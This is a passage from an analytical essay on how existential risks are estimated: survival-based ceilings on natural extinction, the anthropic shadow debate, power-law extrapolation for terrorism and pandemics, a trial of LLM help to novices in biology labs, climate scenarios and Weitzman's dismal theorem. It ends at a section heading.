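That evidence is good in the case of the ozone layer. Scientists had measured ozone loss over Antarctica, and in 1987 measurements from a research aircraft there showed that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, a product of the suspected gases, was high. This supported the proposed mechanism. After governments restricted the gases, their concentration in the air stopped rising and then fell. NASA scientists later simulated a world that had kept producing them, and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. That figure comes from a model, but scientists had checked the model's chemistry against the real atmosphere. The evidence shows that the restrictions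 prevented a catastrophe, but not that they prevented human extinction.

The Y2K bug is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke on 1 January 2000. The bug was real, although many people now remember it as a hoax. It made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

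Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few problems. This is the right kind of comparison, and it suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also depended less on computers and could install software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. A better test would compare similar systems with and without the repairs. When engineers set the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and it failed, they had evidence that repairs prevented a failure, at least in that machine.

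Nuclear war offers no such comparison, because we can't observe a world in which people ignored the warnings. Near misses show that war was possible, but they don't show that treaties or warnings prevented it. If AI turns out to be harmless, people who warned about it may say that their warnings were the reason. To support that claim, they'd need to identify a dangerous behaviour that researchers had measured, a precaution that reduced it, and preferably a system that did worse without that precaution.

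### The survival bound

Humanity's long survival allows a more exact calculation than any list of forecasts does. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Because humanity has survived undiscovered hazards as well as known ones, the limit covers both. Adding up the risks of known hazards would leave out the undiscovered ones.

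They assume a constant yearly rate of extinction, μ. The chance that a species lasts at least t years is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is the species' total lifespan. To find the rate at which survival would have had only some small chance L, set e^(−μt) equal to L and solve, which gives μ = ln(1/L) / t.

Fossils from Ethiopia date *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago. If L, the probability of surviving that long, is one in a million, ln(1/L) is 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 gives a maximum extinction rate of 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. If L is one in ten, ln(1/L) is 2.3 and the maximum rate is about 1 in 87,000 a year. Older starting points give lower limits.

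| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives survival a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk that gives survival a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

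The "one in a million" figure is the chance that humanity would survive 200,000 years if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000. It isn't the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the fossils. But the evidence is so strong that only someone who started out very confident in such a high risk could reasonably still think it likely.

An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7% a century, and 1 in 87,000 to about 0.1%. Ord's estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics add up to about 0.02% a century, well below both upper limits. That total is above the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year (about 0.01% a century) from the whole history of *Homo*, but his estimates include unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so the two don't conflict.

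The calculation assumes a constant rate, but if the risk rose and fell, it still limits the average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared the ceiling with other records. Estimates from fossils put the typical rate for mammals at no more than about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, far below 1 in 87,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. A count of 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years averages one every 30 million years.

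One recent estimate is that supervolcanoes produce an eruption of over 1,000 cubic kilometres every 17,000 years. If each one killed everybody, the risk of extinction would be above the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. But people evidently can survive such eruptions, since people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, which was the largest in two million years.

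### The anthropic shadow

One worry about using survival as evidence is that only survivors can do it. Suppose intelligent life could evolve only on a planet that had gone 10 million years without a large asteroid strike. Anyone who evolved there would find 10 million years without a large strike in the planet's history, however common strikes were on other planets. This is an observation selection effect. *Memetic Judo #1* raises the same objection to the argument from failed prophets, because a forecast of extinction can come true only once and nobody would be left to record it.

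Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the effect could distort their ceiling. They added a stage called observerhood, when a species becomes able to study its own past, and counted only histories in which the species reached it before going extinct. They assumed in turn that observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, by chance at a rate that rises over time, after several steps in sequence, or after a fixed period.

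If the extinction rate is constant, the distortion is small. Even if observers normally took billions of years to evolve, the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 would rise only to about 1 in 12,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The reason is that if human-like species usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast. They would look back on about 1,000 years of history, and hardly any would look back on 200,000.

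The method fails if observers always take 200,000 years to appear, because every observer would then see at least that much survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed period implausible because it rules out any chance of science arriving early. They cite evidence that timing varies: art and advanced tools appeared in Africa up to 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before similar behaviour spread through Europe. This is suggestive, but early art is only indirect evidence that science could have arrived early.

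Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, had made a much stronger claim, that the selection effect systematically hides the risk of deadly natural events. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among worlds with survivors, the share that had an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

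So the true chance, 1/2, is 5.5 times the chance survivors would estimate from their own history. The gap grows as the eruption gets deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they recommend putting no confidence in estimates from the historical record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this calculation answers the wrong question. It starts with a known risk and works out what survivors would see. People estimating a risk start with what they see. If there are n periods and k eruptions, none of them fatal, and q is the chance of surviving an eruption, the probability of that record is

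[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The eruptions' deadliness enters only through the term q^k, which doesn't contain p and so doesn't affect which value of p fits the record best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency. Suppose survivors find two eruptions in 22 periods. That record is about 5,000 times as probable if the chance of an eruption per period is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. A world with an eruption in half its periods, each with a nine-in-ten chance of killing everyone, would almost never last 22 periods. Ćirković and colleagues' result leaves out this evidence from survival.

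Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's record and would exist whether or not humanity had died out. Jill can treat a long quiet period as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack, on Earth, should reach the same estimate because he has the same record. Jack couldn't have seen a fatal eruption, but Thomas denies that this affects the weight of what he did see. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion with an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. If the inhabitants already know that history, the colour gives them no further evidence about the risk.

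An analogy makes the shadow persuasive. A fishing net with six-inch holes can't show whether a pond has small fish. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the big holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. In the same way, humanity's survival so far is evidence about the risk, even though any human who checks will find that humanity has survived.

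On this view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues didn't need to correct their ceiling, because they treated humans becoming observers as background information when it is part of the evidence. If becoming observers takes 200,000 years, humanity had to survive that long first, which would be very unlikely if the extinction rate were high.

Thomas's case does depend on how people should reason about who and when they are, which philosophers dispute. trammell, a forum writer who works on economics at Stanford, has discussed theories on which some effect may remain, but doubts that it deserves the name. For the original argument, trammell prefers a comparison with rain. Someone who has seen no rain for a month shouldn't conclude that rain is impossible, but each dry day is a reason to think it less likely, and the same goes for catastrophes.

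Some researchers still defend the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that humanity may live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue, so that a small human push could set off runaway warming, as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. But a hazard with a constant yearly chance is never overdue, so the argument works only if pressure builds up over time and the selection effect that Thomas disputes is real.

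There is little physical evidence for the shadow. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the known impact craters and saw a gap where large, recent ones should be. A commenter in *[Link]: Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* replotted the data and found even less sign of the shadow, with one impact inside the supposedly empty region.

For natural hazards, it makes little difference who is right. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) calculated a limit meant to avoid the selection effect. If cosmic disasters that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. They concluded, at 95% confidence, that such disasters happen less than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler method gives 4.5 billion, and at either rate nobody alive has reason to worry about them.

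### Hazards without a long record

Thomas's argument helps the critics in one respect, so defenders can't dismiss every failed forecast of extinction merely because nobody would have been alive to record a correct one. But the amount of evidence still depends on how long people have lived with the hazard, and people have lived with the hazards in the top rows of Ord's table for only a short time.

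Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their ceiling to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With t = 81, the same formula gives humanity a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long even at a yearly extinction risk of 2.8%. For a ten-year-old technology, the corresponding risk is about 21%. Hardly anyone believes the risks are that high, so surviving these technologies so far rules out almost none of the estimates people argue about.

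Natural and human-made risks can also mix. An asteroid too small to do global damage could explode over a city and look like a nuclear attack, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley. The ceiling on natural risk is still somewhat useful in such cases. Someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 under the strictest ceiling. Critics can reasonably ask what caused that increase.

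Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also argue that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, his lower figure would put the risk of extinction that year at about 1 in 3,000, over four times the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 for natural risks. But Kennedy's odds were his impression during a crisis, the one in a thousand is an assumption made for the example, and we can't use fossils to improve either number.

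## Estimating extreme pandemics from smaller ones

Fossils provide little evidence about the danger from weapons or engineered germs, so some researchers start with smaller disasters, which have happened often enough to count, and extrapolate to larger ones that have never happened. They usually use a power law, in which each tenfold rise in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. A power law is a straight line on a graph with both axes in powers of ten, so it is easy to extend to an event that kills everyone.

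titotal did this with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, to show what goes wrong. The data, on over 13,000 attacks, are apparently those that Clauset and Woodard (2012) analysed in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They cover deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and in the last ten years of that period about 8.3% of the attacks killed at least ten people. Among attacks of that size, the chance of at least x deaths is roughly

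P(X ≥ x) = (x / 10)^(−1.4)

so attacks that are ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. With x at 8 billion, the chance is about 1 in 3 trillion. If terrorists keep up the 2007 rate of some 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 50 years will bring about 8,300 attacks that kill ten or more. Multiplying the two gives a chance of extinction of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which is titotal's result.

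titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The data span about three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. The largest attack on record, on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people in New York by the count that Clauset and Woodard used, and an attack that killed everyone would be about three million times as large. If the line curved down very slightly, the result could be a thousand times lower.

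The slope also changed over the period, ranging from 1.5 to 3 according to titotal. These figures use the exponent researchers usually give, which is for attacks of exactly a given size. It is one higher than the exponent in the formula above, so 1.4 there corresponds to 2.4 here. Changing only the slope in the calculation above gives these results.

| Exponent | Chance that an attack kills everyone within 50 years |
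|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 2.4 | 3 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 77 trillion |

Clauset and Woodard asked a more modest question, whether a terrorist attack as large as 11 September was an outlier. They estimated a 30% to 35% chance of at least one such attack in the 40 years they studied. Two other curves fitted the data about as well but gave 19% and 11%. The choice of curve therefore changed the estimate about threefold, even though the attack was only about six times as large as the next largest.

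Critics writing in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard answered that the sizes of attacks follow a surprisingly regular pattern worldwide, so the frequency of small attacks may be a good guide to that of large ones. That is a reasonable argument for extending the pattern to an attack a few times larger than any on record, but a very weak one for extending it to an event three million times larger.

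### The tail of the epidemic record

Death tolls from epidemics have a much heavier tail than those from terrorism. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed over 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics caused most of the deaths. In their fitted tail, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare.

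A power law this heavy has an infinite average. Each larger size of epidemic is rarer, but not by enough to offset the extra deaths, so the average keeps growing as larger sizes come in. The real average can't be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H × ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

where Y is the death toll, L is the smallest toll they count and H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. The formula hardly changes small tolls but stretches the largest ones towards infinity. A toll of 100 million becomes about 101 million, while 7 billion becomes about 18 billion. They fitted the power law to the stretched numbers and then converted the results back. This raised the average epidemic from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million.

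*Tail risk of contagious diseases* concluded that pandemics may threaten humanity's existence. But the deadliest epidemic in its data, the Black Death, killed well under half of the people alive, so estimating the risk of extinction means extending the fitted power law beyond the data. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, explained them as well as a power law. The power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its slope also steepened as Corral raised the minimum death toll for including an epidemic, as it would if the true curve were log-normal.

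Corral's two fits, a power law and a log-normal, look almost the same within the range of the data but imply very different risks beyond it. Of epidemics that kill at least 33,000 people, about 1 in 55 would kill half of the 2020 population under the power law, compared with about 1 in 850 under the log-normal.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues avoided the population cap by measuring each epidemic's intensity, the share of humanity it killed per year. Intensity has no fixed maximum, since an epidemic that killed everyone in six months would have an intensity of 200% a year. They listed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had usable death tolls. They again found a heavy tail, in which an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times as rare.

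At the rate of new outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu about once in 400 years. At the higher rate in 1918, the expected interval was 91 years. They also estimate a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That estimate assumes a pandemic eight times as intense as the one recorded, because lockdowns and other measures had prevented many deaths. For the recorded intensity, they give an average interval of 59 years, which implies a chance of about 82% over the same lifetime.

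In a conference abstract of the same title, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that killed most of humanity would now come at least once in 12,000 years, or about 0.8% a century, if a vaccine took a year to arrive. Killing half of humanity in a year would take an epidemic about 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most intense in their data. They also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so the curve mostly describes epidemics among people who had little means of fighting them. Even a pandemic this severe could leave billions of people alive.

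Humanity has survived too long for all such lines to continue to extinction. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives such events a yearly chance of about 2%. He found that frequency is inversely proportional to the share killed, so events that kill 10% should have a yearly chance of about 0.2%. Extending his line to 100% would give extinction a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, nearly three times the upper limit of 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from humanity's long survival. Either the frequency falls faster for the largest disasters, or the last five centuries were far more dangerous than the rest of human history.

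### Three estimates for engineered germs

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are over 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe, so the record of natural epidemics covers only the smaller of the two risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to estimate the chance of extinction from biological weapons. They used three methods because there were no past cases to count. They warned that each method gave only a rough first guess.

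Their first method used an informal survey taken at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants gave a median chance of 2% that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the answers highly subjective.

For their second method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research on potentially pandemic germs would start a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to include research in other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

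Their third method used a power law. For chemical and biological terrorism, they assumed that the chance of an attack killing at least x people is x^(−0.5), which gives a 0.000014 chance of over 5 billion deaths per attack. They also assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction. For war, they used x^(−0.41) and assumed one new war every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in 10% of the wars that killed over 5 billion people, and that 10% of those wars would end in extinction.

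| Method | Chance of extinction per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | – | 2% (by 2100) |
| Research on dangerous germs | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 in a million | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 5 in 10 million | 0.005% |

The survey's estimate is over 100 times the highest calculated result. Each calculation depends on a number that nobody measured, so the calculations are less objective than they look. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", though they meant it to be very conservative. Changing it to 1 in 100 would multiply the result by 100.

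For the terrorism estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a formula for attacks that kill at least one person, and they assume one such attack a year. But of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite from 1972 to 2014, only one killed anybody (the anthrax letters of 2001, with five deaths). Assuming one deadly attack every 42 years would make the estimate 42 times smaller. They also illustrate the slope with the Aum Shinrikyo cult's attacks, which had over 1,000 casualties, but nearly all of those people were injured, not killed, and the weapon was a nerve gas.

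The slope matters even more. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie had used the slope of 1.4 that fits terrorism in general, their yearly chance would have been about 1 in 400 trillion. A shallower slope is defensible because Clauset and Woodard report a heavier tail for unconventional weapons, but there have been few deadly attacks with such weapons from which to measure it.

### Thorstad's objections and the dispute about experts

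Ord's 1 in 30 is about 240 times the highest calculated result and over 20,000 times the lowest. Thorstad argues on his blog Reflective Altruism that Ord hasn't justified a number that high. One case he disputes is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that wanted biological weapons to wipe out humanity. The cult is good evidence that some people have that aim, but poor evidence that they can achieve it, since its attempts to use germs killed nobody.

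Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separately disputes the value of reducing the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years, so even a tiny reduction in risk saves an enormous number of future lives. Thorstad replies that this ignores the other things that could kill those people. If Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 applied to every century, humanity could expect to last only about 600 years, and preventing one extinction would be worth nearly 2,700 times less. A defender can answer that the risk may fall after a few dangerous centuries. Neither argument changes the estimate of how likely an engineered pandemic is.

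Thorstad also claims that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate, and has called this uncontroversial. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people share Ord's concerns, replied that he hadn't shown that most experts are sceptical. He had cited a group of health researchers at King's College London, a panel on bioweapons that one of them had convened, and a paper by another team. These sources show that some experts are sceptical, but nobody had counted how many hold the opposite view. Some of the sceptics may also have meant only that a catastrophic attack is very unlikely soon, and the risk over a century could still be larger.

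Thorstad reported that generalists in a forecasting tournament had lowered their median estimate of existential risk from biology from 0.1% to 0.01%. One reader noticed that he left out the subject experts, who had raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. The experts' figure is roughly within the factor of three that Ord allowed around his own estimate of 3.3%. Thorstad's narrower complaint still holds, because the experts' 1% is an opinion and the calculated methods give far lower figures.

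### Why engineered germs might not fit the record

Millett and Snyder-Beattie list good reasons to doubt that any disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and escape detection and treatment. They cite only one mammal that disease drove extinct, a rat on Christmas Island. Some Native American peoples lost over 90% of their members when several new diseases struck at once after Europeans arrived, but some people still survived.

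Natural selection may also limit how dangerous natural diseases become, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly can lose chances to spread. A person who designs a germ doesn't have to accept that trade-off. No existing disease combines the worst known levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment, but different diseases have reached each extreme separately. For this reason, *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) argues that most of the catastrophic risk from biology comes from people, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

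If they're right, extrapolating from past epidemics could greatly underestimate the risk, because the worst pandemics may no longer arise the way past ones did. Extrapolation could also overestimate the risk if vaccines and surveillance improve. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that such advances could cut the risk by many orders of magnitude. Steinhardt argues that novelty alone is a poor reason to expect a catastrophe, since many new technologies have appeared without causing one on the scale he considers. He thinks engineered germs deserve more concern because they copy themselves, as the germs behind history's worst epidemics did.

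### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Much of the concern about future attacks is that AI could give dangerous skills to people who lack them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the warnings as resting on limited evidence, since nobody has yet carried out such an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested one part of the concern. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 could use the internet without AI.

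Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on completion, but this doesn't rule out that AI helps.

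Their other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

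The trial is a good reason to distrust inferences from test scores to practical danger. Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests, yet they made little measurable difference to whether beginners finished the laboratory tasks. But a group that wanted to cause a catastrophe might recruit trained scientists, and the trial didn't measure how much AI helps them. A novice who completed the tasks would also still be far from making a germ that could end humanity. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable ones. Higher scores on biology questions are evidence that a newer model knows more, but measuring how much more a novice can do with it requires another laboratory trial.

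## Climate change: extreme warming and the step to extinction

To estimate the chance of an extreme pandemic, researchers have to extend a curve fitted to smaller ones. Climate scientists have a better basis for forecasting, a physical theory they can test, but it covers only part of the path from emissions to human extinction. Forecasting extinction from climate change requires four estimates: how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming it will cause, how much harm the warming will do, and whether that harm could kill everyone. Scientists know most about the warming and least about whether the harm could kill everyone.

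### Emissions and the worst-case scenario

Climate modellers work with scenarios because nobody can predict what governments will do about coal in 2070. The best-known scenario, from 2011, is RCP8.5 (short for "representative concentration pathway"). The number is the extra heat that human activity would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its designers meant it to be a high scenario, at about the 90th percentile of those then available that assumed no climate policy, and it includes an enormous expansion of coal use.

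Many people came to treat this extreme case as the expected one. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts used RCP8.5, and that people often called it "business as usual", implying that it would happen without a concerted effort to cut emissions. The mistake was easy to make because the other three scenarios in the set all assumed some climate policy. In a later scenario, SSP5-8.5, greenhouse gases trap the same amount of heat, and the world is rich, grows fast and runs on fossil fuels.

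Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, asked other scientists to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more than some estimates of all recoverable coal. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3 °C of warming above the pre-industrial level. They also repeated the common view that coal use had peaked in 2013, which was wrong, since the world burned record amounts in the early 2020s. But those records were only slightly above the 2013 peak and nowhere near a fivefold increase.

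Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. The scenario's total emissions to date were within 1% of the real ones, and they thought it the best match for stated policies up to 2050. That is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios start from the same place and take decades to separate. In the same comparison with the newer scenarios, two middling pathways also fit better than SSP5-8.5. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think that changing a label achieved much. He has a point, since a study of what 4 °C of warming would do to people can still be correct if that much warming has become less likely.

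Modellers have now replaced the scenarios. Climate centres around the world run a shared set through their models so that they can compare results, and Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the next set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policies and the recent trend in emissions. They don't claim that such emissions were implausible in 2011. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they acknowledge that plausibility is subjective and that the future could fall outside the scenarios' range.

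In Van Vuuren and colleagues' new top scenario, called High, emissions are meant to be as high as is plausible. Governments abandon their climate policies, countries stop cooperating, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because the materials for batteries run short. People burn considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves contain, but less than the estimated total in the ground. They say this is not a business-as-usual scenario.

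The table compares High with three older scenarios. The figures for the older scenarios are best estimates and 90% ranges from the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

| Scenario | Yearly CO2 emissions | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | Double by 2050 | 4.4 °C (3.3 to 5.7) |
| SSP3-7.0 | Double by 2100 | 3.6 °C (2.8 to 4.6) |
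| High (CMIP7) | About a third above today's in 2100 | Almost 3.5 °C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Near today's until about 2050, then falling | 2.7 °C (2.1 to 3.5) |

The High emissions scenario is lower than the old worst case, but the climate may respond more strongly than expected. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, written by a consortium of the modellers who build such scenarios, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

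All the new scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to farms, economies and societies. Van Vuuren and colleagues did this so that researchers who use the scenarios to study damage don't count it twice. They admit that the omission matters most for the High scenario. A world badly damaged by warming might not be rich enough to keep burning so much coal, so the most extreme emissions and the most extreme damage may not occur together.

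### How much the planet would warm

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles and stays there. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. "Very likely" means a 90% chance, which leaves about a 5% chance that sensitivity is above 5 °C. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the 5 °C limit.

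Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so

eventual warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

where S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is its level before industry. With S at 3 °C, warming of 10 °C would take about ten times the pre-industrial concentration, or 2,800 parts per million. With S at 5 °C it would take only four times, or 1,120. The level now is about 430. The formula is only a rough guide to very hot climates, because S itself may change as the planet warms.

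Climate models have a good record on temperature. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with the observations. Some of the others were wrong because they assumed the wrong future emissions, and after a correction for actual emissions, 14 of the 17 agreed. The failed doomsday forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected are therefore a poor reason to distrust the physics. But the models were tested on only about 1 °C of warming, which can't show that they would be as accurate at 5 °C.

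### The harm that warming would do

Economists have mostly studied the harm from mild warming. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, observed that existing studies generally covered rich countries and warming of up to 2.5 °C. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he called these studies "extremely crude".

Economists estimate losses at higher temperatures by extending a curve from lower ones. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, complained in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that they usually made the loss grow with the square of the warming only because that was familiar. Suppose that 2.5 °C of warming costs 2% of the world's output. At 10 °C, the loss is 32% if it grows with the square of the warming, but 128%, more than the world's entire output, if it grows with the cube. At 1.25 °C, the two curves give losses of 0.5%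 and 0.25%, a difference too small to detect in real economic data.

Tipping points make the extension even less reliable. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes abruptly or can't easily change back. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, defended their model of what tipping points would cost, but said the evidence was highly uncertain and their estimates were probably a lower bound.

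### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman thought this ignorance about extremes could matter more than everything economists knew. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the dismal theorem, which states that the expected loss is infinite if the tail is heavy enough and the loss has no limit. Nordhaus found a simpler version with the same logic.

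Let c be the share of people's normal consumption that remains after a disaster. Economists often assume that as c approaches zero, the loss of wellbeing grows in proportion to

c^(1 − α)

where α measures how strongly people dislike risk and is greater than 1. If α is 2, the loss is proportional to 1/c, so people who lose nine-tenths of what they have left are ten times as badly off. As c approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

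Next, suppose that the chance of consumption falling below c is proportional to c^k. A small k means a heavy tail. The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Every further tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the loss by 10^(α − 1) and divides its probability by 10^k, so its contribution to the sum changes by a factor of

10^(α − 1 − k)

If α is less than 1 + k, this factor is below 1, so worse disasters add less and less and the sum is finite. Otherwise, the contributions never shrink and the sum grows without limit.

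| Dislike of risk, α | Tail, k | Effect of a further tenfold fall on the contribution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100 times smaller | Finite |
| 2 | 0.5 | About 3 times larger | No limit |
| 4 | 3 | No change | No limit |

A society that took an infinite expected loss literally would spend nearly everything it had on reducing the risk.

Weitzman expects a heavy tail because people have to estimate the shape of the risk from limited evidence. The chance that a result from a bell curve falls more than six standard deviations above the average is about 1 in a billion if the average and spread are known, but roughly 1 in 1,000 if both have to be estimated from six observations. Having to estimate them turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks like a power law. Weitzman applies this tail to the logarithm of the loss, which makes the tail of the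 loss itself much heavier.

He thought climate change was a clear case of too little evidence. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that over 800,000 years, carbon dioxide never rose by more than 25 parts per million in a thousand years. When he wrote, it had risen by that much in the previous ten years. Most climate models of the time also left out the methane that further warming could release from frozen soil and the seabed.

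### Nordhaus's reply

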